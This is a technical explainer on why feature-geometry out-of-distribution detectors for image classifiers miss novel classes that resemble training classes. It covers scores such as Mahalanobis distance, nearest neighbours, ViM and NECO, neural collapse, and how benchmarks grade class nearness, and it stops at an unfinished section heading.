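# Why detectors based on feature geometry miss unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes

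## What feature-geometry detectors measure

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the training data. An image classifier needs this check because its list of answers is fixed. Suppose a classifier covers 150 species of bird and a user uploads a photograph of a 151st. The classifier computes a probability for each of its 150 species, which together sum to one, and picks the most probable. Any species it picks is wrong, because the correct answer is "none of these". A detector adds that option by computing a single number, called a score, for each input and rejecting the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

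Many detectors compute the score from the geometry of the network's features. Just before its final step, the network turns the photograph into a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and photographs of the same species tend to produce vectors that lie close together. A vector far from all of these clusters suggests that the bird belongs to an unlisted species. These detectors can therefore miss an unlisted bird whose vector lies inside the cluster of a listed species.

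### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a data source as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not the classes, as when a bird species from the training set appears in a pencil drawing or a foggy photograph. Semantic shift changes $P(Y)$ because inputs now come from other classes, and the images change too. Most users want a classifier to name the bird in the fog but decline to name a species absent from its training labels. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where it can make sense to reject any input that departs from the training data. But most of the research concerns semantic shift, and there "out-of-distribution" (OOD) normally means "from a novel class", a class absent from the training labels. Inputs that come from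 the training classes and from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID).

Open-set recognition is a related field that studies how to classify known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. It differs from OOD detection mainly in how researchers build the tests. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for instance by training on 150 species and holding out 50 more, whereas OOD researchers train on a whole dataset and use other datasets as the unfamiliar inputs. In both fields, the detector must not reduce closed-set accuracy, which is the classification accuracy on test images of the training classes.

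Novel inputs differ in how much they resemble the training data. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts a test set as near if it differs from the training data only by semantic shift, and as far if it adds an obvious covariate shift. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes, the near sets include CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in a hundred other classes, and the far sets include handwritten digits and surface textures. In looser use, near-distribution inputs are novel inputs that resemble the training data in content or in image statistics. An input can resemble the training data in one of these ways but not the other. *OpenOOD* counts pictures of clothing as near to handwritten digits because the background style is similar, although the content is different. An ordinary photograph of a bird species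 missing from a bird classifier's training classes resembles the training data in both ways. A spurious OOD input belongs to a novel class but contains a cue that was associated with one of the classes in training, such as open water behind the bird.

### From photograph to score

The layer just before the final linear classifier outputs a vector $h \in \mathbb{R}^p$, the feature of the input. The classifier has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each of the $C$ classes and computes the logits $\ell_c = w_c^\top h + b_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{\ell_c}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. A feature-geometry score uses distances, residuals, norms or angles in the space of $h$, while a logit score uses only the logits.

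Most feature-geometry scores need a few statistics of the $N$ training features. The mean of the $N_c$ features of class $c$ is $\mu_c$, the mean of all of them is $\mu_G$, and the pooled covariance is $\Sigma$:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

"Pooled" means that each feature's class mean is subtracted from it before all the classes are combined into one matrix. $\Sigma$ therefore measures how widely features scatter around their class means in each direction, but not how far apart the classes are.

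Let $S(x)$ be a score for which higher means more familiar. The usual threshold accepts 95% of held-out ID images. Setting it requires no OOD images, which helps because nobody has a representative sample of the novel inputs a detector will meet. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that this threshold accepts as familiar, so lower is better. These count as false positives because the convention treats ID inputs as the positives. The other common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain it as the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

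### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked last-layer features through this stretch for three families of network on seven image datasets. The features moved towards one rigid arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties, with arrows marking convergence as training goes on:

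- NC1, variability collapse. The features of each class shrink onto their class mean: $\Sigma \to 0$.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame. Measured from the global mean, the class means become equally long, $\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|-\|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\|\to 0$, and every pair forms the same angle, whose cosine tends to $-1/(C-1)$. No set of $C$ equally spaced directions can be further apart.
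- NC3, self-duality. The classifier's weight vectors point the same way as the centred class means: $w_c/\|w_c\|-(\mu_c-\mu_G)/\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|\to 0$.
- NC4, nearest class centre. The classifier's decision reduces to choosing the closest class mean: $\arg\max_c\,(w_c^\top h+b_c)\to\arg\min_c\|h-\mu_c\|$.

With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, which fits in a plane. With $C$ classes, the arrangement needs $C-1$ dimensions. Kim and Yoon (2026) point out in *MahaVar* that some networks, such as a transformer with 768-dimensional features, have too few dimensions to form this arrangement for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

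Full collapse is a limit, and training often stops well before an ordinary network gets close to it. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, argue that the trend still appears early enough to be useful. The larger problem is that all four properties describe training features. They determine where the features of listed species go but not where those of an unlisted species will fall, so a detector that relies on collapse also needs an assumption about novel inputs.

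### Distance to the training features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the distance score from which most later ones descend. They model the features of class $c$ as a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu_c$ and give every class the same covariance $\Sigma$. The log density of a feature under its nearest cloud is then, up to constants, the negative squared Mahalanobis distance:

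$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_{c}\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures each deviation in units of the usual spread in that direction. A displacement of 0.4 is small where training features typically vary by 1 and very large where they vary by 0.05, but Euclidean distance is the same in both cases.

They expected Gaussian clouds because such clouds, with a shared covariance, produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. This is only suggestive, because other distributions produce that form too. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard test of multivariate normality on a trained classifier's features, and the features of each class failed it. A score can still rank inputs sensibly when its density model is wrong, but the theory no longer guarantees that it will. Several variants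 adjust the basic distance. Relative Mahalanobis distance compares it with the distance to the training data as a whole, Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) first scales features to unit length, and *MahaVar* adds the variance of the distances across classes.

Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian model altogether. They scale every feature to unit length, $z=h/\|h\|_2$, store the scaled features of the whole training set, and measure how far away the $k$-th closest one is:

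$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=-\|z-z_{(k)}\|_2 .$$

The cluster can now have any shape. The method uses $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100, so a few stray training images cannot make an empty region look populated. It also avoids inverting $\Sigma$, which can be numerically unstable. However, it needs the stored features at test time, and the scaling discards the length of $h$.

### The part outside the main subspace

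Training features have many coordinates but tend to vary mostly within a flat subspace of fewer dimensions. A feature with a large component outside that subspace is odd whatever class it resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, turn this into a score in three steps. They move the origin to $o=-(W^\top)^{+}b$, where the columns of $W$ are the weight vectors and $^{+}$ marks the pseudo-inverse, so that the biases drop out of the logits. They find the $D$ directions along which the shifted training features are largest (the top eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are those features). The remaining directions form the columns of a matrix $R$, and the length of the feature's projection onto them is the residual:

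$$\text{Res}(x)=\|RR^\top(h-o)\|_2 .$$

The detector treats an input with a high residual as unfamiliar. $D$ is chosen by convention. *In or Out?* (2023) follows the original advice and sets $D$ to 1,000 for features with 2,048 dimensions or more, 512 for those with between 768 and 2,048, and half the feature dimension for smaller ones.

The attraction of the residual is that it can use information the logits lack. Any component of $h$ perpendicular to every weight vector leaves all the logits unchanged, however large it is. The price is that the residual is, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) puts it, class-agnostic: it carries no information about which class the input resembles or how closely. Wang and colleagues blame this for its weaker showing on photographs of plants and animals, where the differences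 between classes are fine. Their remedy, ViM, treats the residual as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. They multiply it by a constant $\alpha$, the average largest logit on training images divided by the average residual, and take the softmax probability of the extra class as the score. Ranking inputs by that probability is equivalent to ranking them by

$$\alpha\,\text{Res}(x)-\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c},$$

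so a large residual counts against an input and large logits count in its favour.

### Length and angle

The simplest score is the length of the feature, $\|h\|_2$, with short features counting as unfamiliar. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain why training should lengthen familiar features. Without the bias, the logit for class $c$ is $\ell_c=\|h\|\,\|w_c\|\cos\theta_c$, where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the feature and the class's weight vector. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards one, and a longer feature at the same angle raises that probability further. *T2FNorm* (2023) adds an intuition about individual coordinates. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so a positive coordinate indicates that some pattern from the training classes is present, and an image without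 those patterns yields a short vector. Liu and Qin reason from NC2 that class means spread out around a centre must lie some way from it, while nothing in training pushes a novel class outward.

These arguments apply better to a photograph of a brick wall than to a warbler from outside the training classes, which has most of the same patterns as a warbler from a training class. Even for easier inputs, the last layer is not always the right one to measure. Yu and colleagues found that unfamiliar images sometimes activate the last block of a network strongly, so they measure the norm at whichever block best separates training images from jigsaw-scrambled copies.

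Angles leave length aside. Under NC1 and NC3 a centred training feature ends up pointing along the weight vector of its class, so Liu and Qin measure the angle between the two, with $c$ the predicted class:

$$\text{pScore}(x)=\cos(w_c,\,h-\mu_G)\,\|w_c\|_2 .$$

A threshold on this quantity accepts every feature inside a cone around the weight vector, and the factor $\|w_c\|$ widens the cone for classes with larger weights. The score uses an angle rather than a distance because a distance requires the ratio between the lengths of weight vectors and class means, which is hard to estimate before collapse is complete. The full detector, NCI, adds back a small multiple of the feature's length, giving $\text{pScore}+\alpha\|h\|_1$, where $\alpha$ is a tuning constant.

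Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, use the angle to a subspace instead of to a single class. If $P$ projects onto the leading $d$ principal directions of the training features, then

$$\text{NECO}(x)=\frac{\|Ph\|_2}{\|h\|_2},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the feature and that subspace. For vision transformers they multiply the ratio by the largest logit. Their assumption about novel inputs is explicit. They propose a fifth property of collapse, by which the average OOD feature becomes perpendicular to every class mean as training goes on.

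### Scores from the classifier's outputs

Feature-geometry detectors are usually compared with three logit scores. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is $\max_c p_c$. Maximum logit (MLS), from *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019), is $\max_c \ell_c$. Energy, the second term of the ViM ranking, is $E(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$, and lower energy means the input is more familiar.

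MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change it. It also gives familiar inputs low scores when listed classes resemble one another. If two listed sparrows are nearly identical, a clear photograph of either may score near 0.5 because the probability is split about evenly between them. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the maximum logit to avoid this problem, since a second large logit does not reduce the first.

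### A worked case with three species

In a simple example, a classifier has three listed species and three-dimensional features. The class means are $(1,0,0)$ for the sparrow, $(-0.5,0.87,0)$ for the finch and $(-0.5,-0.87,0)$ for the warbler. They average to zero and, up to rounding, have equal lengths and pairwise cosines of $-1/2$, as NC2 requires. The weight vectors equal the means, and the biases are zero. The classifier therefore uses only the first two coordinates, and the third is pure residual. Collapse is incomplete, so training features scatter around their means with a standard deviation of 0.1 along each of the first two coordinates and 0.05 along the third.

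A photograph of a listed sparrow has the feature $(0.95,-0.1,0.05)$. A photograph of an unlisted bunting that looks much like a sparrow has $(0.9,0.1,0.05)$, and a photograph of a house number has $(0.2,0.1,0.4)$.

| Score | Listed sparrow | Unlisted bunting | House number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to sparrow mean | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.25 | 3.00 | 129 |
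| Distance to sparrow mean at unit length | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| Residual | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Norm | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Cosine to sparrow mean | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| NECO ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| MSP | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Maximum logit | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Energy | −1.34 | −1.32 | −1.11 |
| ViM ranking, with α = 25 | −0.09 | −0.07 | 8.89 |

The third row shows what the nearest-neighbour score would be if every training feature equalled its class mean. The softmax probabilities are low only because the weight vectors are short.

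The house number fails every test because its feature is far from the sparrow mean, well off the plane, short, and at a wide angle to the nearest weight vector. The bunting passes every test. It scores slightly worse than the example sparrow on several rows, but sparrows vary, so it should be compared with sparrows in general. If their features follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distance averages 3, the number of dimensions, which is exactly the bunting's value. About 39% of sparrows lie further out, and the threshold that accepts 95% of sparrows is 7.81. If every novel input landed at the bunting's distance, AUROC would be 61%, somewhat better than guessing, and FPR95 would be 100%, because every novel input would fall within the threshold. The ViM row shows that combining scores does not help either, because the residual adds nothing.

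The coordinates are invented, and only real data can show whether novel species have features near the bunting's. But the example shows a limit of the fifth property that Ben Ammar and colleagues propose. If each listed species has an unlisted one beside it, with features at 0.9 times the class mean plus 0.05 along the third coordinate, the average of the three unlisted species' features is $(0,0,0.05)$. This average is perpendicular to every class mean, so the property holds exactly, yet each of the three species has a NECO ratio above 0.99.

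## Building a test set and grading its difficulty

To find out where the features of real unlisted species fall, a tester needs photographs of species the classifier never learned and a ranking of those species by how closely they resemble the training species. Without the ranking, the tester can't tell whether a mediocre average comes from a detector that always misses the few species most like the training species or from one that is weak on all of them.

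### What counts as a new class

When one dataset is split into known and novel classes, as in open-set recognition, the known and novel photographs differ mainly in their class. But the definition of a class can still be unclear. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, imagine a classifier that has learned from Labradors and British Shorthair cats and then meets a poodle. The poodle is novel if the labels stand for breeds, but not if they stand for dogs and cats, and two training classes are too few to show which definition applies.

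Older open-set tests have the same weakness. In one, the classifier learns four CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and the novel inputs include bees, porcupines and babies from CIFAR-100. A detector that rejects the bees may be responding to the kind of object or only to colours and textures that never appear around vehicles. Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark mostly from datasets whose classes vary in one respect, such as bird species, car model or aircraft variant. A network trained on 100 bird species has had a fair chance to learn what distinguishes one species from another. They also added an ImageNet version, which is far larger but whose classes don't vary in a single respect.

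### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

For ImageNet, the known classes are the standard 1,000. The candidates for novelty come from ImageNet-21K-P, a tidied version of the full ImageNet database with about 11,000 classes, after removal of the 1,000 known ones. All the class names belong to WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a tree, so that "elephant" sits below "mammal", which sits below "vertebrate". Vaze and colleagues measure the distance $d(u,k)$ between a novel class $u$ and a known class $k$ as the length of the path between them in the tree, and then add up the distances to all the known classes:

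$$D(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u,k).$$

They sort the candidate classes by $D$ and pick 1,000 with low values for a Hard split and 1,000 with high values for an Easy split.

The bird version uses CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species labelled for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Photographs of one species don't all show the same attributes, because birds differ by age and sex and a branch may hide the feet, so each species gets a row of 312 frequencies, one per attribute. Vaze and colleagues scale every row to unit length and use the dot product of two rows as the similarity between the two species. They then rank each novel species by its similarity to the most similar known species.

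An invented example with three attributes (yellow breast, hooked bill, streaked wings) shows the arithmetic. A known warbler has the row $(0.9, 0, 0.3)$, a known shrike $(0, 1, 0.4)$ and a novel goldfinch $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. The goldfinch's similarity is 0.95 to the warbler and 0.22 to the shrike. Its grade is the higher of the two, 0.95.

The choice of which 100 bird species to treat as known affects how hard the other 100 are to detect, so Vaze and colleagues also drew a million random choices and kept the one that left the hardest novel species. The split is therefore deliberately extreme, and a detector would probably score better if the 100 known species were chosen at random.

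Cars and aircraft have no comparable attribute table in the benchmark, and their grades come from the class names.

| Dataset | Known classes | Easy | Medium | Hard | What makes a novel class hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 | High attribute similarity to one known species |
| Stanford Cars | 98 | 76 | – | 22 | Same make and model as a known car, but another body type or year |
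| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 | Same family as a known aircraft, but another variant |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | Low total WordNet distance |

Vaze and colleagues combine the Medium and Hard grades when they report results. They call the car grades the most troublesome because two model years of one car may look identical or quite different, and the name doesn't indicate which.

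### Why the total distance can mislead

Summing a novel class's distances to all known classes can obscure its similarity to one of them. Suppose a classifier knows ten classes, one sparrow and nine tools. A novel finch is at distance 2 from the sparrow and 12 from each tool, so its total is $2+9\times12=110$. A novel toy is at distance 8 from all ten, so its total is 80. The toy therefore ranks as the harder novel class, even though the finch is much closer to a known class.

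This is backwards for feature-geometry detectors. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores depend only on what lies closest to the input, so nine distant tools don't help either detector reject the finch.

With 1,000 known classes the problem grows. In a tree, the path from $u$ to $k$ climbs to their lowest shared ancestor $a$ and descends again, so

$$d(u,k)=\text{depth}(u)+\text{depth}(k)-2\,\text{depth}(a).$$

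Summing over $k$ counts the depth of $u$ a thousand times. If two novel classes branch off from the known ones at the same points but one sits two links lower, their totals differ by 2,000. Moving one known class from distance 12 to distance 2, which gives the novel class a close relative, changes its total by only 10. The number of levels WordNet has in one part of the tree can therefore affect the total more than a close relative does.

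AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on the ImageNet Hard split than on the Easy one, so the total distance is still somewhat informative on average. But it is a poor guide to any single class, and a tester who wants classes that closely resemble the training classes would do better to sort by the smallest distance, as the bird version in effect does.

### Other ways to grade closeness

Openness, the oldest measure in open-set recognition, is nearly useless for grading difficulty because it depends only on how many classes appear in training and how many in testing. For a bird classifier, a test with 50 warbler species absent from its training set has the same openness as a test with 50 kinds of lorry. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly drawn novel ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by about 0.6 points, roughly a tenth of the difference between their Easy and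 Hard splits.

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed confusion log probability, which grades novel classes by how often a classifier would mix them up with known ones even after learning both. They train five classifiers on the known and novel classes together, show them held-out images of the novel classes, and add up the probability that lands on known classes. With $\mathcal{K}$ the known classes, $T$ the held-out novel images and $\bar p_k(x)$ the average probability of class $k$ over the five networks,

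$$\text{CLP}=\log\Big(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}}\bar p_k(x)\Big).$$

Values near zero mean the novel data is close to the training distribution, and large negative values mean it is far away. The measure works for a single class or a whole dataset. It is asymmetric because it uses only images from the novel classes.

A single label for a dataset can hide large differences between its classes. *OpenOOD* counts all of CIFAR-100 as near for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but Winkens and colleagues find that its classes range from −7.4 to −0.8. If the logarithm is natural, the five networks put about 45% of their probability on CIFAR-10 classes for the most confusable CIFAR-100 class and about 0.06% for the least. Leopards are near because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs, while oak trees and oranges are far. When the roles are reversed, CIFAR-10 classes range only from −4.5 to −2.6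 against CIFAR-100. House numbers range from −12.1 to −7.6 against CIFAR-10, so the farthest CIFAR-100 classes are about as far from CIFAR-10 as the nearest digits. An average over CIFAR-100 therefore mixes easy and hard cases, and two detectors with the same average may fail on different classes.

Computing confusion log probability requires collecting labelled images of the novel classes and training five networks on them. The measure also doesn't quite match the detector's task, because it shows whether a network trained on both classes can separate them. The detector uses a network trained on only one of the two, and that training may not have required the network to encode the difference.

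Using an existing network takes less work. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to embed images from the known classes and from each candidate test set. They then computed four distances. Two of these, the Fréchet and kernel inception distances, compare the two sets of embeddings as wholes and ignore labels. The third is the angle from an image to the nearest known-class centre, and the fourth compares an image with text descriptions of the known classes. They used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort the test sets into near, mid and far groups. The order was fairly stable across other versions of CLIP (rank correlations of at least 0.83), and a second clustering algorithm produced identical groups.

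They preferred three groups to two because a single "far" group hid differences between scores. For one transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied for best on the combined far group. When that group was split into mid and far, a reconstruction-error score did best on the mid group, and the residual score and ViM did best on the far group.

This method requires no training, but its grades are relative to the candidate pool. K-means with three groups always produces a "near" group, even if every candidate is far from the training classes. The pool consisted of scene photographs, house numbers and textures, with no held-out sibling classes, so "near" here is a much weaker condition than Hard in the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The two label-free distances also grow when image style changes, even if the objects stay the same.

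### Difficulty defined by the model under test

All of these measures assign a class the same closeness whichever detector is under test. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) deliberately builds a separate test for each model, because a test built from one model's mistakes is unfair to that model and of little use for judging the others. The paper criticizes ImageNet-O, a test set made of images on which one network, ResNet-50, was wrongly confident. Of the 525 networks the paper tested on ImageNet-O, ResNet-50 did worst.

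Galil and colleagues start from the full ImageNet database and remove the known classes, then any class that is a broader or narrower term for a known one ("bear" when "brown bear" is known). They then remove parts and wholes that tend to share a photograph (pool table and pool ball), followed by duplicates under different identifiers. Each remaining class supplies 200 images. The model's average confidence on 150 of them is the severity of the class, and the other 50 are for testing. They sort the classes by severity and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), which contains an earlier description of the construction, reports 12,563 novel classes and hence 11,564 windows. Eleven of these windows, at evenly spaced percentiles, become severity levels 0 to 10. Level 5 is the median difficulty for that model, and at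 level 10 detection is close to guessing.

Grading classes by the model's confidence is a sensible way to find out how badly a detector can perform for a given model and score, but it can't show that resemblance is the reason. A class enters level 10 because the model was confident about it, so the detector is almost guaranteed to do poorly there, even on new images. Testing whether near classes are harder requires a grade of nearness that is independent of the detector's own output.

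| Grading | What the tester needs | What makes a novel class near |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Class counts | Nothing; it ignores resemblance |
| Total WordNet distance | Class names in WordNet | Short paths to known classes on average |
| Highest attribute similarity | Attribute labels for every class | One known class with similar visible traits |
| Confusion log probability | Labelled novel images and five training runs | Networks taught both still mix them up |
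| CLIP distances | Images and a pretrained CLIP model | Similar embeddings, from content or style |
| Severity level | The model, its score and 200 images per class | High confidence from that model |

The rankings could differ widely on a pair such as a cue ball and a ping-pong ball. The two differ mainly in what people use them for, and Galil and colleagues point out that somebody who knew neither game could easily confuse the pictures. A tree organised by meaning may put them far apart, while any measure based on images will put them close together.

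Galápagos fur seals are a more troubling case, because a detector missed nearly all of them even though a classifier can learn to tell them from sea lions. *In or Out?* reports that a classifier trained on the larger ImageNet, which has a class for fur seals, named 92% of them correctly and mistook only 6% for sea lions. By the logic of confusion log probability, the two are therefore fairly easy to separate. But a Mahalanobis detector on a strong transformer, for which "sea lion" was a known class and "fur seal" was not, accepted 98% of the fur seals as familiar.

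A tester can also be too strict about what counts as different. The viceroy butterfly mimics the monarch and can be reliably distinguished from it by a black line across the hindwing. Every model that Galil and colleagues studied called more than half of the viceroys monarchs. The researchers keep such pairs in the test by default but let users drop them, which seems right because the distinction is essential to an entomologist but may not matter in a general photo app.

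### When the novel images contain known objects

All of this assumes that the novel images contain no objects from the known classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein) checked 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet for objects from its 1,000 classes, and found two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the class itself overlaps with a known one, as "hayfield" does with "hay" or, in the Semantic Shift Benchmark, "rainbow lorikeet" does with "lorikeet". In incidental contamination, the class is novel but the photograph also contains a known object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate beside a table knife.

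| Test set | Images that contain a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | 41.6% |
| Test set of Galil and colleagues | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the larger percentages could be off by about five points either way, which isn't enough to matter. The figure for Galil and colleagues is the most instructive because they had already filtered fairly carefully by class name. Filtering by name can't detect what else is in a photograph, and WordNet names are unreliable anyway. For example, "police dog" is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of any other dog class in the WordNet tree, yet most of its photographs show German shepherds.

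The effect on a score is easy to write down. If a share $p$ of the test images are contaminated, then for both FPR95 and AUROC

$$\text{measured}=p\cdot(\text{value on contaminated images})+(1-p)\cdot(\text{value on truly novel images}).$$

If contaminated images looked exactly as familiar as ordinary known images, the usual threshold would accept 95% of them. A flawless detector would then get an FPR95 of about 40% and an AUROC of about 79% on the Hard split, where $p=0.416$, and an AUROC of about 73% on the Easy split. Those ceilings are too low, since the maximum logit score of Vaze and colleagues reached 78.7% on the Easy split. The contaminated images must therefore look less familiar than ordinary known ones, presumably because the known object is often small or half hidden. Contamination still makes detectors look worse than they are, and because the Easy split has more of it, the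 true difference between the splits is probably larger than the 5 to 6 points measured.

Contamination also distorts comparisons between detectors. In one photograph, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges. The stronger of two networks recognised the oranges and gave a confident answer, which counted as a false positive. The weaker one guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein removed the contaminated images from Species, FPR95 fell by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score and by 25.6% for MSP. On Places it fell by 26.3% and 19.6%, respectively. Contaminated images therefore caused part of the apparent weakness of feature-geometry scores on these tests. The fur seal results show that contamination does not explain all of it, because those images had been checked manually.

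That check produced NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", with 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and the rest include foods, places and household objects. The three researchers inspected the images themselves and interpreted the definitions of known classes broadly, so that doubtful cases counted as known. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the known class lists "orangutan" among its names, even though the class's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. They kept the northern elephant seal because it isn't a sea lion by biological criteria. To help them remember the thousand known classes, they displayed the five that a network considered most likely for each image. They discarded an image if any known object was even partly visible, if they couldn't tell, or if the novel animal was missing, as in photographs of tracks.

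They argue that no one can automate this filtering for difficult images, because software that could do it would already have solved the detection problem. The argument is strong, and the need to filter by hand limits how large a clean and difficult set of ordinary photographs can get. NINCO is also limited because its classes were chosen for variety and difficulty, not sampled from a larger population, and are not graded by how closely they resemble the training classes. Users have to look at results class by class, because an average over 64 classes hides separate problems such as doughnuts (84% accepted, usually as bagels) and cat-faced spiders (91% accepted, as barn spiders).

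### Newer test sets

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses NINCO, together with ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked set. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) object that NINCO is small, that ImageNet-OOD draws on images many networks have already seen in pretraining, and that neither lets the tester control how fine the distinctions are. They also object that the bird, car and aircraft datasets have few images per class and usually require a pretrained network.

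Their alternative is a set of 3.1 million images in 444 classes, taken with an industrial sorting machine that drops small objects, such as grains, nuts, sweets, stones and coins, past a camera in front of a constant blue background. The team ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine after every run and photographed each object once. The images have no scenery that could contain an object from a known class, and lighting and style barely vary, so a difference between known and novel images is very likely a difference between the objects.

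ICONIC-444, a dataset by Krumpl and colleagues, comes with four ready-made tasks. The Wheat task has 12 kinds of wheat as known classes and 375 near classes with 500 images each. The far set has 51 non-food classes, and there are also "extreme" images, some from ordinary photograph collections and some synthetic. Because the dataset has 387 food classes in total, "near" covers every food class except the 12 kinds of wheat, including sweets and snacks as well as rye, barley and triticale. A tester interested in close relatives should therefore score the other cereals separately. ICONIC-444 has plenty of images for that, whereas CUB's Hard set has 991. The dataset can't test the influence of natural backgrounds, because it has none.

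### An order of work

For the owner of a bird classifier, the steps fit together as follows.

1. Write down what makes two birds different classes. If the labels mean species, then a juvenile or a subspecies of a listed bird is known, however odd it looks.
2. Decide which network the test is about. For a method still in development, withhold species from the dataset and train on the rest, and repeat this with several random choices if typical performance matters. For a finished classifier, the known species are fixed and the novel ones have to come from elsewhere, preferably from the same kind of camera and setting.
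3. Check what the network saw before this training. ImageNet contains birds, so Vaze and colleagues started their bird, car and aircraft networks from weights learned on pictures of places. How much such exposure matters is uncertain. *In or Out?* reports no special benefit from pretraining on the larger ImageNet for the NINCO classes that overlap with it.
4. Remove candidates whose names overlap with a listed species, including broader terms, narrower terms and synonyms.
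5. Compute the similarity of each remaining species to every listed one from attributes, taxonomy or an independent network. Keep the highest value and a note of which listed species produced it.
6. Sort by that value and fix the boundaries between easy, medium and hard before running any detector. Boundaries drawn afterwards tend to follow the scores.
7. Look at every image. Discard those with a listed bird anywhere in the frame, those with no visible bird, and those that leave the inspector unsure.
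8. Put a few novel species aside for choosing settings such as the $k$ of the nearest-neighbour score, and never report results on them. ICONIC-444 reserves six classes for this purpose.
9. Add some inputs that ought to be trivial. In one of the combinations tested for *In or Out?*, a Mahalanobis detector accepted every completely black image, a fault that a test made only of birds would never have exposed.
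10. Report FPR95 and AUROC for each novel species next to its similarity and its closest listed relative, and only then the averages for each grade.

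## Measuring the gap between near and far novel classes

If a detector scores 70% AUROC on warbler species that were not among its training classes, the tester needs to know whether that is normal for classes so close to the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods on the same near and far test sets. Kim and Yoon later followed the same protocol with newer detection scores and reported results for each test set separately.

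Two claims about these results are easily confused. The first is that every score performs worse on near classes than on far ones. The second is that feature-geometry scores, which often beat logit scores on far classes, lose their lead on near ones. If every score performed ten points worse on near classes, the ranking would stay the same and there would be no reason to switch scores. The evidence is stronger for a general drop than for a change in the ranking.

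### The protocol

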